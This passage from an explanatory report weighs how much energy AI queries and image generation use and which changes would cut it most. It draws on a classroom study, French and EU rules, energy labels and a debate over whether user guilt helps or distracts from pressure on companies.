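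The University of Kent tells students in *AI and the Environment* that one query to a large model uses as much energy as running a microwave for eight seconds. For an 800-watt microwave, that is 1.8 Wh. The comparison comes from MIT Technology Review's 2025 investigation and is for a model with about 400 billion parameters. Oviedo and colleagues estimate 0.39 Wh for a query to Llama 3.1 405B, a model of that size.

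Kent asks the least of its students, although its figure is probably too high. It calls placing the burden on individuals "unreasonable and comparatively ineffective", because companies and governments have the power to make the necessary changes. It suggests that students be mindful of AI use, as they might be about boiling a kettle, and be "kind to one another when discussing AI use".

### A design class counts its pictures

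In a workshop that Lupetti and colleagues studied, 49 students and their teacher made 11,072 images. The researchers estimated that this used 32.1 kWh by multiplying the number of images by 2.9 Wh per image, rather than reading a meter. The same number of images would take about 1 kWh with the most efficient model that Bertazzini and colleagues tested, and 45 kWh with the least efficient.

The students used only about one picture in 20, so each picture they used accounts for 59 Wh, twice the high estimate for a kept picture in the medieval king example. On the average American grid, the whole workshop would emit about 12 kilograms of CO2, slightly less than a 25-mile Sunday drive in a gas guzzler.

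Lupetti and colleagues include refusal among the positions open to teachers, for those who conclude that the drawbacks of AI outweigh its benefits. They separate refusal on environmental grounds from worries about plagiarism or lost skills, although in practice people often hold several objections at once. They also suggest that teachers explain how they weighed the drawbacks and benefits. On the researchers' own figures, energy use alone would be a weak reason to cancel this workshop. A teacher could more easily justify the workshop by how much the students learned from making 20 pictures for every one they used.

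### Does any official scheme ask whether AI is needed?

The French specification for frugal AI does. AFNOR, the French standards body, published AFNOR SPEC 2314 in 2024 as a voluntary guide. It calls an AI service frugal if:

- someone has shown that the task needs AI, and that a less resource-intensive solution would not meet the same objective,
- the producer, supplier and customer follow good practice to reduce its environmental impact,
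- they have questioned the need for the service beforehand, and aim to keep its use within planetary limits.

A caricature app could pass or fail the first condition depending on how its makers describe the objective. A captioned template would usually be enough to make friends laugh, but most people who can't draw will need AI to show a particular boss on a particular throne. The specification therefore works better for an organisation choosing software for a defined task.

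It also covers measurement. It divides an AI system's life into seven phases, from data to disposal, and names two high-priority and four medium-priority environmental indicators. When Léobet and colleagues applied it to the Lucie language model, they stopped before the phase in which people use the model.

None of the nine recommendations that the French regulator Arcep made in May 2026 is for people to use AI less. Arcep wants public authorities to collect and publish environmental data on AI, and European rules to require chip suppliers and the main AI companies to be more open. It also wants environmental conditions on innovation funding and public purchasing. One of its four themes is enabling users to choose a service by its environmental impact. In tests Arcep ran with a government digital agency, some efficient models answered as well as large ones, which suggests that such a choice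 need not mean worse results.

The European Union's AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to record a model's known or estimated energy consumption and give this to the EU's AI Office on request. They do not have to publish the figure, so someone making a caricature may never see it. Klesel and Messer also cite Articles 40(2) and 95(2) as requiring documentation, but these provisions are weaker. Article 40(2) concerns technical standards for reporting and improving resource use, and Article 95(2) encourages voluntary codes of conduct.

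Public energy ratings exist mainly for open models. The AI Energy Score, a project from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, lists the average energy a model uses for a task and the chip used in the test. No such label is standard across the industry. A rating for an image generator would also need a fixed image size and number of steps, because one open model's energy use varied 70-fold with its settings. Even then, the rating would not account for how many attempts a user needs.

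### What each change could save

Aczel and colleagues assume that people make 300 million AI pictures a day. At 2.9 Wh each, these pictures use 318 GWh a year, so if everyone stopped making them, the world's data centres would use about 0.07% less electricity. The table compares this with smaller changes, which are given as percentages of the energy or carbon for one output.

| Change | Who decides | Possible saving |
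|---|---|---|
| Not making the picture | User | All of it, if she would otherwise have made nothing |
| Moving from the least to the most efficient open image model | User or company | 98% of the energy |
| Halving a video's width and height | User or company | Up to 94% of the energy |
| Returning one version first instead of four | Company | 38% of the energy, if half of users accept it |
| Showing an energy label | Government or company | About a third of the energy, under favourable assumptions |
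| Using French instead of average American electricity | Company | 89% of the carbon from electricity, none of the energy |

Abstaining saves the most energy per picture, but changing the default setting can save more overall because it reaches every user. If one user in ten gave up AI pictures, and those users made a tenth of them, the saving would be 32 GWh a year. Suppose instead that every service returned four versions per request, as Midjourney does, and switched to one. If half of users accepted the first and the rest asked for the other three, the average would fall from 4 pictures to 2.5, saving about 119 GWh a year without anyone giving up a picture they wanted.

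The figure for labels depends on people responding as they did in Klesel and Messer's experiment and on the efficient model using a tenth of the energy. The effect would probably be smaller in practice. Patkar and colleagues found that the largest model handled fewer than a quarter of the prompts but used about 89% of the energy, so a label would save little if people ignored it for their most demanding requests.

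Few users would notice a carbon tax of 0.2 cents or less on each picture they keep. On 318 GWh of electricity a year, however, a tax of $190 per tonne would total about $23 million, which would give companies a reason to choose efficient models and cleaner power. A charge for each attempt would affect users more directly, but neither the experiments nor the official schemes tested one.

Cleaner electricity reduces carbon emissions almost as much as the most effective change of model, but only if the clean power is new and not diverted from other customers. It can also use more water. Aczel and colleagues estimate that Swedish electricity has a carbon footprint about 90% below the world average but a water footprint more than double the average.

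More efficient models may also encourage people to make more pictures. Aczel and colleagues therefore want organisations to combine efficiency with a budget, such as a cap on the kilowatt-hours or chip time they use. A university could apply this to a design class by letting each student generate up to 100 pictures instead of banning the tool.

### Does guilt help or distract?

Critics of advising users to limit their AI use think it excuses companies from responsibility. Project Syndicate's *Why Frugal AI Alone Won't Fix AI's Energy Problem* argues that suppliers have far more influence than users, because they choose the model's design, the data centre and the source of electricity. It points out that technology companies themselves promote selective use. As companies build AI into other products, users will also have less control, because they will not know which of their actions trigger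 a demanding computation. Someone who refuses to make caricatures may still trigger an AI summary every time she searches the web.

The Green Screen Coalition's *Within Bounds*, a statement signed by more than 100 organisations, demands measures from companies and governments, including fossil-free data centres, limits on the centres' energy demand, and public figures on water and electricity for each site. Where electricity is scarce, the signatories want schools, hospitals and households to get it first. They also want companies to schedule heavy computing for times when renewable power is available, which would suit non-urgent uses such as making a joke video.

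Others see personal restraint as a first step towards political action. Madani wants users to demand more openness and to push governments to require it. Durham's guidance starts with individual choices and ends with a call for staff and students to press the university to reuse its computers for longer and to teach sustainable use of AI. *GPTFootprint* offers a little support for this view. Its nine users did not send fewer queries, but their average concern about the impact of those queries rose from 3.0 to 3.6 on a five-point scale.

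Concern does not always turn into pressure on institutions. The science teacher who warned her colleagues about water had not heard of anyone trying to change the minds of the school's administration or the district. Klesel and Messer looked for a different problem, that people who choose the efficient model might feel free to use it more, and found no sign of it. This is somewhat reassuring, but they measured prompts over a few minutes and did not measure support for regulation.

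None of these studies tested whether guilt about a picture makes someone more or less likely to support rules for data centres. A researcher could test this by showing a random half of users the footprint of their pictures, then asking everyone to sign a petition for disclosure. Until someone does, people who favour guilt as a political tool can only hope it works, while those who oppose it rely mainly on the fact that companies control more of the energy. Both sides already agree on energy labels like those on cars, which were proposed in Project Syndicate. The labels would require companies to publish figures and leave users to act on them.
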